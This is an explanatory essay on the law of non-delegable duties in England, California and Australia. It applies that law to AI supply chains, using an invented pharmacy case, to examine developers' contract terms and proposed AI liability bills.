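# Safety duties that AI developers should not be able to pass to deployers or users

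## What a non-delegable duty is and who makes up an AI supply chain

A non-delegable duty is a legal duty that stays with a party even when it hires someone else to do the work. If that person's carelessness harms someone, the original party is still liable to the injured person. The idea is part of tort law, under which people who suffer harm claim compensation from those responsible. Courts in England, the United States and Australia have imposed non-delegable duties on employers, schools, car owners, manufacturers and builders.

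AI raises a similar question because AI models often reach the public through several companies. A developer is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model. Many developers sell access through an API, which lets customers use the model while it stays on the developer's or a host's computers. Deployers are the businesses and public bodies that build the model into a product or use it on other people. Some also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. When such a product injures someone, each company in the chain can blame the others. The debate is about which safety duties should stay with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, whatever tasks their customers take on.

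### The ordinary rule

A person who hires an independent contractor, meaning someone in business on their own account, is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence. The hirer must choose the contractor with care, but after that, as Low explained in *Non-delegable Duty of Care* (2015), proper delegation discharges the hirer's duty. For example, if a householder hires a reputable roofer and a falling tile injures a passer-by, the passer-by must ordinarily sue the roofer rather than the householder.

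Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a defendant is generally liable only for its own failures. The main exception is employment. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This does not extend to truly independent contractors, so a business can shed this liability by replacing its staff with contractors. Non-delegable duties matter mostly when a business uses such contractors.

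### Woodland v Essex

The leading modern account of the doctrine comes from a case about a school swimming lesson. On 5 July 2000 a ten-year-old girl from a junior school in Essex went with her class to a pool in Basildon for a lesson that was part of the curriculum and took place in school hours. The county council, which was responsible for the school, had bought the services of the swimming teacher and the lifeguard from Beryl Stopford, an independent contractor who traded as Direct Swimming Services. The council employed neither of them. The girl got into difficulties and suffered a serious brain injury from lack of oxygen. She alleged that the teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent and that the council was liable for it.

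The trial judge struck out the girl's claim that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, and the Court of Appeal agreed by two to one. The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the claim in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), with five judges sitting. It held that if the swimming staff had been careless in teaching or supervising the girl, and she was harmed as a result, the council had breached its own duty. The decision did not settle whether anyone had been careless, because no court had yet found the facts.

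Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, divided the older exceptions into two classes. The first concerns dangerous work. It began with Victorian cases about hazards in public places, and in 1934 the Court of Appeal extended it to "extra-hazardous" operations generally. Lord Sumption thought many of these decisions rested on arbitrary distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary danger. He set this class aside because teaching children to swim is not extra-hazardous on any view.

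The other class depends on a relationship that existed before the accident, such as that between an employer and its workers or a school and its pupils. Most people owe strangers only a duty not to injure them through carelessness. Here the relationship creates a positive duty to protect particular people against particular risks, and that duty is personal to the defendant. The defendant can delegate the work and usually does. Lord Sumption identified five features that these cases share:

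1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or who depends on the defendant for protection against the risk.
2. An earlier relationship places the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and a court can infer from it that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs that duty personally, through employees or through outsiders.
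4. The defendant has delegated to an outsider some function that is an integral part of the duty, and the outsider exercises the defendant's care or custody of the claimant while performing it.
5. The outsider was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

On the facts alleged, the swimming lesson fitted all five. The girl was a child in the school's charge, neither she nor her parents chose the swimming contractor, and the school had undertaken to teach and supervise her. According to Lord Sumption, the control that matters is control over the claimant, so a defendant may owe a non-delegable duty without controlling the place where the contractor causes the injury, in this case the pool.

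Lady Hale agreed and tested the result by imagining three ten-year-olds injured by careless swimming staff. The first attends a fee-paying school and can sue the school under its contract. The second attends a large state school whose education authority employs its own swimming teachers, so the authority is vicariously liable. The third attends a small state school that hires a contractor. Without a non-delegable duty, the third child alone has no claim against her school, although all three had to attend, had to obey the staff and had no say in who taught them. Lady Hale doubted that an ordinary person would see the sense in that difference.

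### Keeping the exception small

Lord Sumption wrote that the main problem was "to prevent the exception from eating up the rule". If any sufficiently risky activity created a non-delegable duty, hardly anyone could rely on having chosen a contractor carefully. He therefore held that the degree of risk cannot determine whether a duty is non-delegable. Ordinary negligence law already deals with risk by requiring more care where the danger is greater.

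The main limit on the doctrine is the distinction between undertaking a function and arranging for someone else to provide it. The UK Supreme Court approved an older decision that an education authority was not liable for a taxi firm's carelessness, because the authority had a duty to arrange and pay for children's transport but not to drive them. It took the same view of the Ministry of Defence, which had arranged hospital treatment for soldiers and their families without undertaking to treat them itself. A school that takes its pupils to a zoo is also not liable for the zookeeper's carelessness. In each case, the defendant can still be liable for its own negligence, for instance in choosing the contractor.

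Later courts have been cautious. *Non-delegable duties*, written by the London barristers' chambers 12KBW eleven years after the ruling, describes how the few reported injury cases to reach the higher courts have confirmed that such duties are exceptional. Low discusses a Singapore case in which an employee drowned in his employer's swimming pool. The judge found most of the five features missing and held that the employer could delegate the duty to provide lifeguards. Low suspects that the features may have narrowed the doctrine, if courts now require them in kinds of cases where older decisions accepted a non-delegable duty without them.

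Low has proposed reversing the default, so that every duty of care is non-delegable unless an exception applies. He told Rohaidi, writing for Singapore Management University, that a person who asks someone else to do a job should be liable if it goes badly. Morgan, in *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort*, objects to the concept of a non-delegable duty itself. Lord Sumption had relied on an analogy with contract, where someone who promises careful work is normally liable for whoever does it. Morgan finds the analogy unconvincing and would rather courts ask openly whether businesses that outsource so much should be vicariously liable for their contractors. Both proposals would in practice widen liability for the party that outsources, and they show that courts or legislatures could set the present limits differently.

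The High Court of Australia recently changed one of those limits in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), a case brought by a man who, as a child, had been sexually abused by a priest. According to a summary by the law firm K&L Gates (2026), the court held that the diocese had breached a non-delegable duty in 1969. It also held that a delegate's deliberate wrongdoing, as well as negligence, can breach such a duty, provided that the harm was reasonably foreseeable and the institution had assumed responsibility for the child's safety. The judges divided five to two and, as Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) reported, overruled part of one of the court's 2003 decisions.

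### How it differs from vicarious and strict liability

The swimming lesson also helps to separate three kinds of liability that are easy to confuse. If the council had employed the lifeguard, it would have been vicariously liable for the lifeguard's carelessness, but the lifeguard would have been the only wrongdoer. Under a non-delegable duty, the council is itself in breach if the lifeguard is careless, whether or not it employs the lifeguard, because its own duty was to see that whoever did the job took care. Under strict liability, the girl would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and she would recover even if the teacher and the lifeguard had both done everything right.

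A non-delegable duty therefore still depends on somebody's fault, though not necessarily the defendant's, which is why commentators disagree over whether to call it strict liability. Low takes one message of *Woodland* to be that a non-delegable duty is not strict liability. Foster (2026), in *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees*, treats the Australian ruling on the diocese as an expansion of the strict liability of churches and other organisations that care for children. Foster's description is fair from the defendant's side, since an institution can choose and supervise its contractors well and still be held liable. But a victim must show that someone did wrong to recover anything, so Low's description is more accurate from the victim's side.

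### Brakes and car dealers in California

American courts reached similar results in cases that did not involve custody. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a Supreme Court of California case, Ramona Rath's brakes failed and she hit a stationary car. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes about three months earlier and installed a hydraulic hose badly, so that it rubbed against a wheel until it wore through. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have spotted the fault.

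Chief Justice Traynor refused the injured driver's request to make motorists strictly liable for brake failure. He reasoned that road accidents often have several causes, such as a brake failure combined with a broken stoplight, and that announcing strict liability without working out who owed what to whom would confuse the settlement of claims. He held instead that motorists have a non-delegable duty to take reasonable care of their brakes. Rath was therefore liable for the mechanic's negligence, and the case went back for a new trial only on the amount of damages.

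Traynor's reasons were mostly practical. The owner benefits from the car, chooses the mechanic, can insist on one with the money to pay damages, and can buy insurance. The vehicle code already required working brakes, which he took as a sign that the legislature considered badly maintained cars a grave danger. His basis for the duty is broader than *Woodland*'s because it depends on how dangerous the activity is and who can best pay for the harm, while the English test for schools and hospitals depends on the relationship between the two parties.

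Four years earlier Traynor had written the judgment in a case about a longer commercial chain. Chester Vandermark bought a new Ford from an authorised dealer. About six weeks later the car pulled to the right on a freeway and struck a light post, seriously injuring him and his sister. Their expert believed the brakes had applied themselves because a piston in the brake system failed to retract. Ford argued that nobody had proved the defect existed when the car left its control. The car had passed through two other dealers before reaching the one that sold it, and that dealer had removed the power steering unit.

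The Supreme Court of California rejected this defence in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (1964). Ford relied on its dealers for the final inspections, corrections and adjustments that made its cars ready to drive. The court held that Ford could not delegate its duty to have its cars reach the final buyer free from dangerous defects, so it could not escape liability by tracing a defect to something a dealer did or failed to do. The claim rested partly on strict liability for defective products, so the case is not a pure example of a non-delegable duty of care. It is still the closest of these cases to the situation of an AI developer whose customers finish the product, though it is debatable whether courts should treat an AI model like a car.

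The dealer was also liable. Its contract with Vandermark limited its responsibility, but the court held that this did not affect a tort claim for personal injury. The court reasoned that making both companies liable gave victims the most protection and was not unfair to the companies, because they could settle the cost between themselves as they continued to do business together. Courts later applied the rule to distributors. Severson & Werson, a California law firm, quotes a decision that Yamaha could not escape liability by arguing that its dealer's work may have caused the defect in a customer's bike.

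### Pafburn and the division of damages

When several parties contribute to the same loss, the law needs a rule about how much the victim can collect from each. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer, which must then recover the others' shares from them. Under proportionate liability, each wrongdoer pays only its own share. If one wrongdoer has no money, the others cover its share under joint and several liability, while the victim bears that loss under proportionate liability.

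The outcome of a dispute about a block of flats in Sydney depended on this difference. The owners' corporation, which represents the flat owners, sued the builder, Pafburn, and the property company Madarina, which had owned the land and commissioned the work. The two companies argued that any liability should be proportionate, and blamed the waterproofing subcontractors, the businesses that made, supplied or installed the aluminium panels, the architect, the building certifier and the local council. New South Wales has a proportionate liability scheme for property damage and economic loss, which applies even if a wrongdoer is insolvent.

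In 2018 and 2019, serious structural damage forced residents out of two tower blocks in Sydney. The New South Wales parliament responded with the *Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020*, which gives everyone who carries out construction work a duty of care to present and later owners. Under the Act, a person who owes the duty "is not entitled to delegate that duty". Another section prevents the parties from contracting out of it.

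The High Court of Australia held in *Pafburn Pty Limited v The Owners* (2024), by four judges to three, that the companies could not reduce their liability in this way. The majority reasoned that the statutory duty is non-delegable, and that state law measures liability for breaching such a duty as if it were vicarious liability for the person who did the work. A vicariously liable party is liable for that person's whole share, so its liability is not reduced. Foster (2024), in *HCA on proportionate liability for breach of building duty*, thought this was good policy as well as a plausible reading, because parliament was unlikely to have wanted flat owners to pursue many businesses to recover in full.

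The dissenting judges read the ban on delegation more narrowly. According to Warlows Legal's *Pafburn Pty Limited v The Owners*, they thought the statute stops a builder from handing its duty to someone else, but only requires the builder to take reasonable care, not to guarantee every subcontractor's work. Only four of the seven judges accepted that a bare ban on delegation makes a company answerable for its contractors' mistakes. A legislature that wants that result in a similar law for AI would do better to state it explicitly.

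The ruling concerned only the companies' written defences, before any trial, and Madarina still denied having supervised the construction at all. The proportionate scheme also excludes claims arising from personal injury, so an injured person in New South Wales did not need *Pafburn* to recover in full from one of several wrongdoers. The case is of wider interest because it shows that a legislature can protect people whom the common law test fits badly, as the New South Wales statute did for flat owners. Judges designed that test around pupils and patients. Rohaidi reports that the Singapore Court of Appeal, faced with a similar complaint about defects in a condominium, applied the five features from *Woodland* and found that neither the main contractor nor the architect owed a non-delegable duty.

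### The task, the claim and the cost

Lord Blackburn, a Victorian judge whom the UK Supreme Court quoted at length, explained in an 1883 case how a non-delegable duty leaves room for contracts. A man was rebuilding his house when his builder cut carelessly into the wall shared with the neighbouring house, and part of that house came down. Blackburn said that the owner was free to employ a builder to take the necessary care, and to obtain an indemnity, a contractual promise by the builder to cover his losses, but that he remained liable to the neighbour.

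A party may try to pass on three things: the task of taking precautions, the claim, so that the victim has to sue somebody else, and the final cost, through an indemnity or a later lawsuit against whoever was at fault. A non-delegable duty stops it from passing on the claim, but not the other two. Rath could leave the brakes to a mechanic and could have demanded an indemnity from him, but the injured driver could still collect from her. Pafburn and Madarina likewise kept the right to bring cross-claims against the businesses they blamed.

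An indemnity is worth only what the party giving it can pay. The legal scholar Glanville Williams argued in 1956 that liability should rest with the person at fault, and that contractors were often richer than the people who hired them. Lady Hale answered that this is hardly true when large organisations outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. If the contractor cannot pay, the party that owes the non-delegable duty bears the loss instead of the victim.

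The same separation clarifies many claims about responsibility for AI. A developer that calls its customers responsible for safety may mean that they should test their products, that injured people should sue them, or that they should reimburse the developer for any damages. Its contracts can require the testing and the reimbursement, but they do not by themselves take away the rights of an injured person who never signed them.

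### An AI supply chain in a pharmacy

An invented example shows who the parties are. A laboratory trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it through an API. A cloud host supplies the computers that run the model but has no part in deciding how it behaves. A software firm with a dozen employees pays for access, fine-tunes the model on several thousand past exchanges between pharmacists and customers, and sells the result as a pharmacy assistant. A pharmacy chain installs the assistant, and one of its pharmacists asks it whether a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin can safely start a particular antibiotic. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, but the assistant replies that there is no problem. The pharmacist hands over the tablets, and the patient suffers internal bleeding.

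The laboratory is the developer here. The software firm is both fine-tuner and deployer, and the pharmacy chain is a second deployer because it uses the product on its patients. The pharmacist is the user, who gives the finished system its instructions. The patient is an injured third party who never used the software and had no contract with the laboratory or the software firm.

These roles can shift. If the chain put the assistant on its website and the patient typed in the question, the patient would be both user and victim. Some developers own the data centres that run their models, so they are also the host. And if the laboratory had released an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and change, the software firm could have built and run the assistant on its own machines without the laboratory knowing it existed.

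Several different failures could lie behind the wrong answer:

- The original model may have been unreliable on drug interactions, and the laboratory may have tested it too little to notice.
- Fine-tuning on brisk, friendly conversations may have taught the model to reassure people and leave out warnings it used to give.
- The software firm may never have checked the assistant's answers against a standard database of interactions.
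- The pharmacy chain may have told its staff to rely on the assistant in place of their usual second check.

More than one of these may be true, and the patient would have difficulty finding out which, because different companies hold the records of training, fine-tuning and use.

Suppose that the patient's losses come to $2 million. A court puts 30 per cent of the responsibility on the laboratory, 50 per cent on the software firm and 20 per cent on the pharmacy chain. The software firm has $200,000 and then goes out of business. The other two can pay whatever they owe. Leaving legal fees aside, the outcome depends on the rule:

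| Rule | Patient receives | Laboratory's final cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportionate liability | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Joint and several liability, with the patient collecting from the laboratory | $2 million | $1.4 million |
| Proportionate liability, plus a non-delegable duty that covers the software firm's work | $2 million | $1.4 million |

The software firm cannot pay $800,000 of its share. The patient bears that loss under plain proportionate liability, and the laboratory bears it under the other two rules. The last row follows the reasoning in *Pafburn*, so the laboratory is liable for the software firm's 50 per cent as well as its own 30 per cent, and then recovers the $200,000 that the firm has.

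Joint and several liability and a non-delegable duty give the same figures here only because the court found the laboratory partly at fault. If the laboratory had taken every reasonable precaution and all the carelessness had been in the fine-tuning, the laboratory would not be a wrongdoer under the ordinary rule, so joint and several liability would not apply to it. A non-delegable duty would still make it liable, but only if the law had already given the laboratory the specific task that the software firm did badly, such as checking that a model still gives safety warnings after fine-tuning. That duty would not cover a pharmacist who ignored a clear warning on the screen, because acting on warnings is the pharmacist's task.

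## What developers' contracts pass to deployers and users

A business that buys access to an AI model usually accepts the developer's standard terms online. Those terms divide the work of checking the product, and the cost when something goes wrong, between the developer and its customer. In the pharmacy example, they would apply between the laboratory and the small software firm that fine-tuned its model.

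OpenAI sells to businesses under a Services Agreement. The clause numbers below are from the May 2025 version. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas's summary of the newer version describes the same cap on liability. The edition that OpenAI offers to the US government, dated April 2026, repeats the clauses on checking outputs and on accuracy word for word. The other main contract discussed here is Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas.

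### Who checks the product

OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the model's outputs and for judging whether they are accurate and suitable for its purpose. The customer is also responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do with the product it has built. Anthropic likewise leaves the customer to evaluate outputs and decide where a human should review them. It also requires the customer to tell its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently.

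OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, set more specific rules. Customers may not automate high-stakes actions in medicine, employment, credit and other sensitive areas without human review. They also may not build or offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The 2025 wording, quoted by the law firm Baker Donelson, prohibited the "provision" of such advice in general. The new wording is aimed more directly at deployers, who have to find the professional.

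Supervision of AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, passes to whoever uses them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what their agents do and require them to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud barred customers from using AI agents for high-risk activities at all.

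The customer is also responsible for its fine-tuning data, at least regarding legal rights to the data. Neither the Services Agreement nor the *Service terms* names a party that must retest a model after fine-tuning, but the general clause on outputs leaves that job to the customer.

A customer can test its own product's answers, but it cannot see how the developer trained the model. Neither OpenAI's 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's terms promise the customer any particular safety testing. OpenAI offers customers independent audit reports, but they concern information security. Its usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing safeguards, while allowing customers to evaluate and benchmark models. The policies do not define where evaluation ends and safety testing begins. A deployer that wants to find out whether users can trick its fine-tuned model into giving dangerous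 answers would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

### Disclaimers and caps

OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Otherwise it provides them "as is", with no promise that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects. Each side's total liability to the other is limited to the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. This limit does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees or indemnities.

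Anthropic's cap uses the same twelve-month measure and expressly covers claims for negligence and strict product liability. The only stated exception is for indemnities, although the cap applies only as far as the law allows. Caps can be much lower in other contracts. OpenAI's terms for merchants who send it product listings limit its own total liability to $1,000.

Open-weight developers usually disclaim even more, because they often give the model away and have no fees on which to base a liability cap. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Under that licence, users decide whether their use is appropriate and accept the risks. The developer gives no warranty and excludes liability for damages, unless the law requires otherwise or it has accepted liability in writing. Users have to protect the developer only against claims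 that arise because they offered their own customers a warranty or took on extra liability.

### Indemnities in both directions

Developers do accept one large risk. If someone sues a paying customer for infringing intellectual property by using the service or its outputs, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment, even if the claim concerns the model's training data. OpenAI gives API customers a similar indemnity for outputs, and neither company caps it. Google Cloud gives its customers a two-part indemnity for generative AI without any change to their existing agreements. Its published list of covered services includes generally available versions of Google's own Gemini, Imagen and Veo models.

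These promises have conditions. OpenAI will not pay if the customer modified the output, had no right to use its fine-tuning files, or switched off or ignored relevant filtering or safety features. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* (2023) excluded claims arising from any fine-tuning by others.

The copyright indemnities show that developers can accept liability for their customers' use of a model. They could write a similar clause for personal injury, promising to pay if the customer kept the safeguards on and stayed within the approved uses. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no such promise. One argument for the copyright indemnity is that only the developer knows what went into the training data, and the same argument applies to dangerous behaviour that a customer could not have found by testing.

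For most other claims, the customer promises to protect the developer. OpenAI's customers must cover its damages and legal costs when a third party's claim relates to the customer's application, its inputs and outputs, or a use that broke the agreement. Anthropic's customers must cover only claims related to the inputs and other data they provide, or to uses that break its usage policy, its service-specific terms or certain other restrictions. They don't have to cover a claim just because they built the product it is based on.

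### The pharmacy contract, clause by clause

Suppose the laboratory in the pharmacy example uses OpenAI's terms. The software firm is the "Customer", its assistant is a "Customer Application", the pharmacists are "End Users", and the patient has no role in the contract.

Several terms apply before the assistant goes on sale. Clause 5.4 bars the firm from processing protected health information unless it signs a separate healthcare addendum. The firm's fine-tuning examples would probably contain such information unless it had removed names and other identifying details. Under clause 4.3 the firm guarantees that it had the right to submit its inputs.

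The usage policies require appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. A pharmacist who considers each answer before acting on it would probably meet this requirement, but a website where patients typed in their own questions might not. OpenAI also says in its *Service terms* that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Some medical use is still allowed, because the same section makes customers responsible for following healthcare law, and OpenAI itself sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. But this statement would still help the laboratory argue that the firm had chosen a risky use.

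After the injury, the firm might complain that the original model was unreliable on drug interactions. The laboratory would answer that clause 4.3 made the firm responsible for checking accuracy and that clause 12.2 excluded any promise of accuracy. The firm would have a stronger claim if it could show that the service did not match its documentation. Even then, clause 14.2 would limit its recovery to a year's fees, unless the laboratory had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully.

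The firm's liability has no such limit. If the patient sues the laboratory, clause 13.2 makes the firm cover the damages and legal costs because the claim relates to the firm's application, and clause 14.2 exempts indemnities from the cap. Clause 13.2 has no exception for the laboratory's own carelessness. As worded, it would make the firm pay the full amount even if a court found the laboratory solely at fault, although a court might read the clause narrowly.

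Take the earlier $2 million loss, with the laboratory 30 per cent responsible, the software firm 50 per cent and the pharmacy chain 20 per cent. Suppose that joint and several liability applies and that the patient collects everything from the laboratory, which then recovers $400,000 from the pharmacy chain. Leaving legal fees aside, what the laboratory finally pays depends on the software firm's finances:

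| Software firm's finances | Laboratory's final cost without the indemnity | Laboratory's final cost with the indemnity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can pay all it owes | $0.6 million | Nothing |
| Has only $200,000 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |

If the firm can pay, the indemnity saves the laboratory $600,000, and the firm bears $1.6 million of the loss. But if the firm has only $200,000, the indemnity saves the laboratory nothing, because the laboratory could have claimed that money without it as the firm's share of the damages.

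Under proportionate liability, the indemnity could even leave the patient worse off. The patient would claim the firm's $1 million share from the firm, and the laboratory would claim the $600,000 it had paid the patient. If they divided the firm's $200,000 in proportion to their claims, the patient would get $125,000 and the laboratory $75,000. Without the indemnity, the patient would get all $200,000.

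Anthropic's terms might treat the firm better. The laboratory could not demand payment simply because the firm had built the assistant. It could still argue that the patient's claim was "related to" the pharmacist's question, which is an input, or to the fine-tuning examples, which are data the firm provided. The outcome would depend on how broadly an arbitrator read "related to". Anthropic's terms cancel the indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from the protected company's fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the contract, but not from its ordinary negligence.

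### What an injured stranger can still claim

These clauses do not bind the patient, who never agreed to the twelve-month cap, the arbitration clause or the class-action waiver. The patient can sue the laboratory in tort for the full loss. Clause 16.10 of OpenAI's agreement gives outsiders no rights under the contract, so the patient could not enforce the firm's promise to check the outputs, but it does not remove tort rights. Even the car buyer in *Vandermark*, who had signed the dealer's contract, kept his injury claim.

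The patient would still have to prove a case against the laboratory, which might cite its terms to argue that the software firm or the pharmacist had ignored its warnings. If the patient wins, the software firm may have to reimburse the laboratory under the indemnity, unless a statute voids that clause.

A person who uses a developer's chatbot directly is in a weaker position than someone who has no contract with the developer. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force since 8 October 2025, are a contract between the company and the individual user. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, users agree to pay Anthropic's legal costs and damages in disputes arising from their use of the service or their breach of the terms. If the patient had asked such a chatbot the warfarin question at home, the developer could rely on the patient's own agreement. Local law determines how much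 that agreement would help the developer against an injured consumer.

### Contracts that are not public

The published terms mainly show how developers treat small customers like the software firm, because larger ones can negotiate. Under clause 16.2, an order form signed by OpenAI and a customer overrides the standard agreement wherever the two conflict, and such forms are rarely public. The software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal in January 2026 to put OpenAI's models into its products, but the companies did not disclose the terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). A large deployer may have obtained a higher cap or had the indemnity removed, but outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

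OpenAI's terms for the US government are a rare published exception. They omit the customer's indemnity and remove the liability cap for personal injury or death resulting from the licensor's negligence. The agency instead promises that its applications will not lead to third-party claims against OpenAI. If it broke that promise, its liability would apparently fall under the twelve-month cap, whereas an ordinary customer's indemnity has no cap.

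OpenAI attributes changes of this kind to procurement law, so they are weak evidence of what a private customer could negotiate. But they show that the company will sell its models without the indemnity when the law requires it. The same edition also adds duties for agencies that use the API in OpenAI's government-certified environment. These agencies must moderate the content that passes through their applications, and if they build a chatbot, they must restrict its topics or base its answers on trusted documents.

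## The case for duties developers cannot pass on

Some lawmakers, scholars and campaign groups want the law to override contracts like these and keep certain safety duties with the developer. In the United States they have mostly turned to product liability, the branch of tort law that makes manufacturers pay when defective goods injure people. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made this argument at a Senate hearing on AI agents in September 2026. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, and if a recklessly made one does serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

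### What only the developer knows

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, makes the argument in detail in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026. According to the bill's findings, frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, test results and control mechanisms that determine whether a model is reasonably safe, and they routinely use contracts to shift liability to companies with "limited ability to test, safeguard, or avoid" the harms.

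The software firm in the pharmacy example could ask the model a thousand questions about drug interactions and mark the answers, but it could not find out whether the training data included outdated prescribing guides, or whether the developer had found the weakness during its own testing and released the model anyway.

A flaw in the original model also reaches every product built on it. Suppose 500 companies build health products on the same model, and a proper test for dangerous drug advice costs $40,000. If every company runs the test, they spend $20 million between them, and those that find the flaw can only work around it. The developer could run the test once and retrain the model for everyone. Deployers would still have to check what they had added, so this argument is much weaker for flaws they introduce.

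The patient cannot do any of this testing and may not know that the pharmacist used AI. Suing afterwards is also hard, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the expertise needed to interpret a developer's records belongs to current or former employees of frontier companies. Former employees may still own shares, and independent testers depend on the companies for access to their models. An injured person may therefore struggle to find an expert who is able and willing to testify.

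### The model bill

The model bill would make a frontier AI model a product under state law, even if the developer delivers it as an online service. This matters because product liability generally covers goods, not services, and Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a good or a service. The bill would also stop defendants from arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

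The developer counts as the manufacturer unless someone else made a "substantial alteration" to the model. The alteration must have changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and it must be the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause direct enough to create legal liability. Routine fine-tuning, writing prompts and connecting the model to a company's documents do not qualify. The bill also excludes any modification that the developer knew, or should have known, the model's release would enable. A developer that relies on the exception must prove both the alteration and the causal link.

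The laboratory in the pharmacy example would probably remain the manufacturer. It sold fine-tuning as a service, and training a model on several thousand customer conversations looks routine, even if the resulting assistant left out warnings. The laboratory would be much like Ford in *Vandermark*, which could not escape liability by tracing a defect to its dealer's work.

The bill does not define "routine", so lawyers would argue over what it means. The exception would also shrink over time, because developers can hardly call weakened safeguards unforeseeable once researchers have shown that a type of fine-tuning causes them. Open-weight developers know that anyone can retrain their models, so they might almost never be able to use the exception.

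A manufacturer is liable only if the model was defective. Courts would apply the state's existing tests for defects and also consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model in time, how well its safeguards resisted misuse, and how thoroughly the developer had tested it. The testing factors include retesting after fine-tuning. If courts applied that to fine-tuning by customers, a developer with thousands of such customers would have much more work. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them. This rule might help the patient as much as the manufacturer label does.

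The bill voids any contract term that requires another company in the chain to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. Developers could still promise to indemnify their customers. Defendants could also recover shares of the damages from one another. The court would divide the damages according to how much each defendant contributed to the harm and the defect, what each knew about the risks, and how close its actions were to the injury.

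In the pharmacy example, the ban would leave the laboratory with its own $600,000 share of the loss. OpenAI's standard indemnity would otherwise pass that share to the software firm. The ban would make no difference to the laboratory if the firm had only $200,000. The bill therefore fixes the developer's responsibility to the victim, but the final cost still depends on each company's share of the blame and ability to pay.

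The bill's wording could weaken even that protection, because it makes companies jointly and severally liable "to the extent" that their acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm. A developer might argue that this phrase limits its liability to its own share, but the right to recover money from other defendants would then have little purpose.

### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a federal bill with similar aims on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937, would let injured people and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. They could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. They could also sue over an unreasonably dangerous defect without proving carelessness. In a statement from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, Durbin said the bill "will force AI companies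 to develop their products with safety in mind".

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day of its introduction and has not become law. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it is enacted before then. It differs from the model bill on several points:

| Issue | Model bill | AI LEAD Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes by a customer | The developer remains the manufacturer unless it proves a substantial and unforeseeable alteration | The developer escapes strict liability only if the harm came solely from a deliberate change that it had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated |
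| Missing evidence | The court may draw conclusions against a developer that did not keep its records | The court may infer a defect from the type of accident |
| Contract terms | Indemnities in favour of a frontier developer are void | Terms that waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability are unenforceable |
| A company that cannot pay | Other companies at fault may have to cover its share | The deployer may have to pay what an insolvent developer owes |

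Under the AI LEAD Act, a court would have to decide whether a cap of twelve months' fees is unreasonable. The court might also uphold an indemnity in the developer's favour, because an indemnity does not limit what the developer owes the victim. The model bill is clearer on this point.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer can also be liable when victims cannot reach the developer. Suppose the software firm had built its assistant on an open-weight model from a foreign laboratory outside the jurisdiction of US courts. A deployer, such as the pharmacy chain, could then be liable for everything the laboratory would have owed. It could claim the money and its legal costs back from the laboratory, but that claim may be worth little if the laboratory is insolvent or out of reach. If the developer is before the court and can pay, the court must dismiss any deployer that did not substantially modify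 or intentionally misuse the product. Deployers would therefore have a reason to choose developers that can pay, much as Chief Justice Traynor expected motorists to choose mechanics who could.

The bill has no matching rule that makes a developer liable in place of an insolvent deployer, although a small deployer is more likely than a frontier developer to run out of money. If both contributed to the harm, each is jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording mixes joint and several liability with proportionate liability. If courts read it as proportionate, the pharmacy patient would bear any part of the software firm's share that the firm could not pay.

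### The Senate push of September 2026

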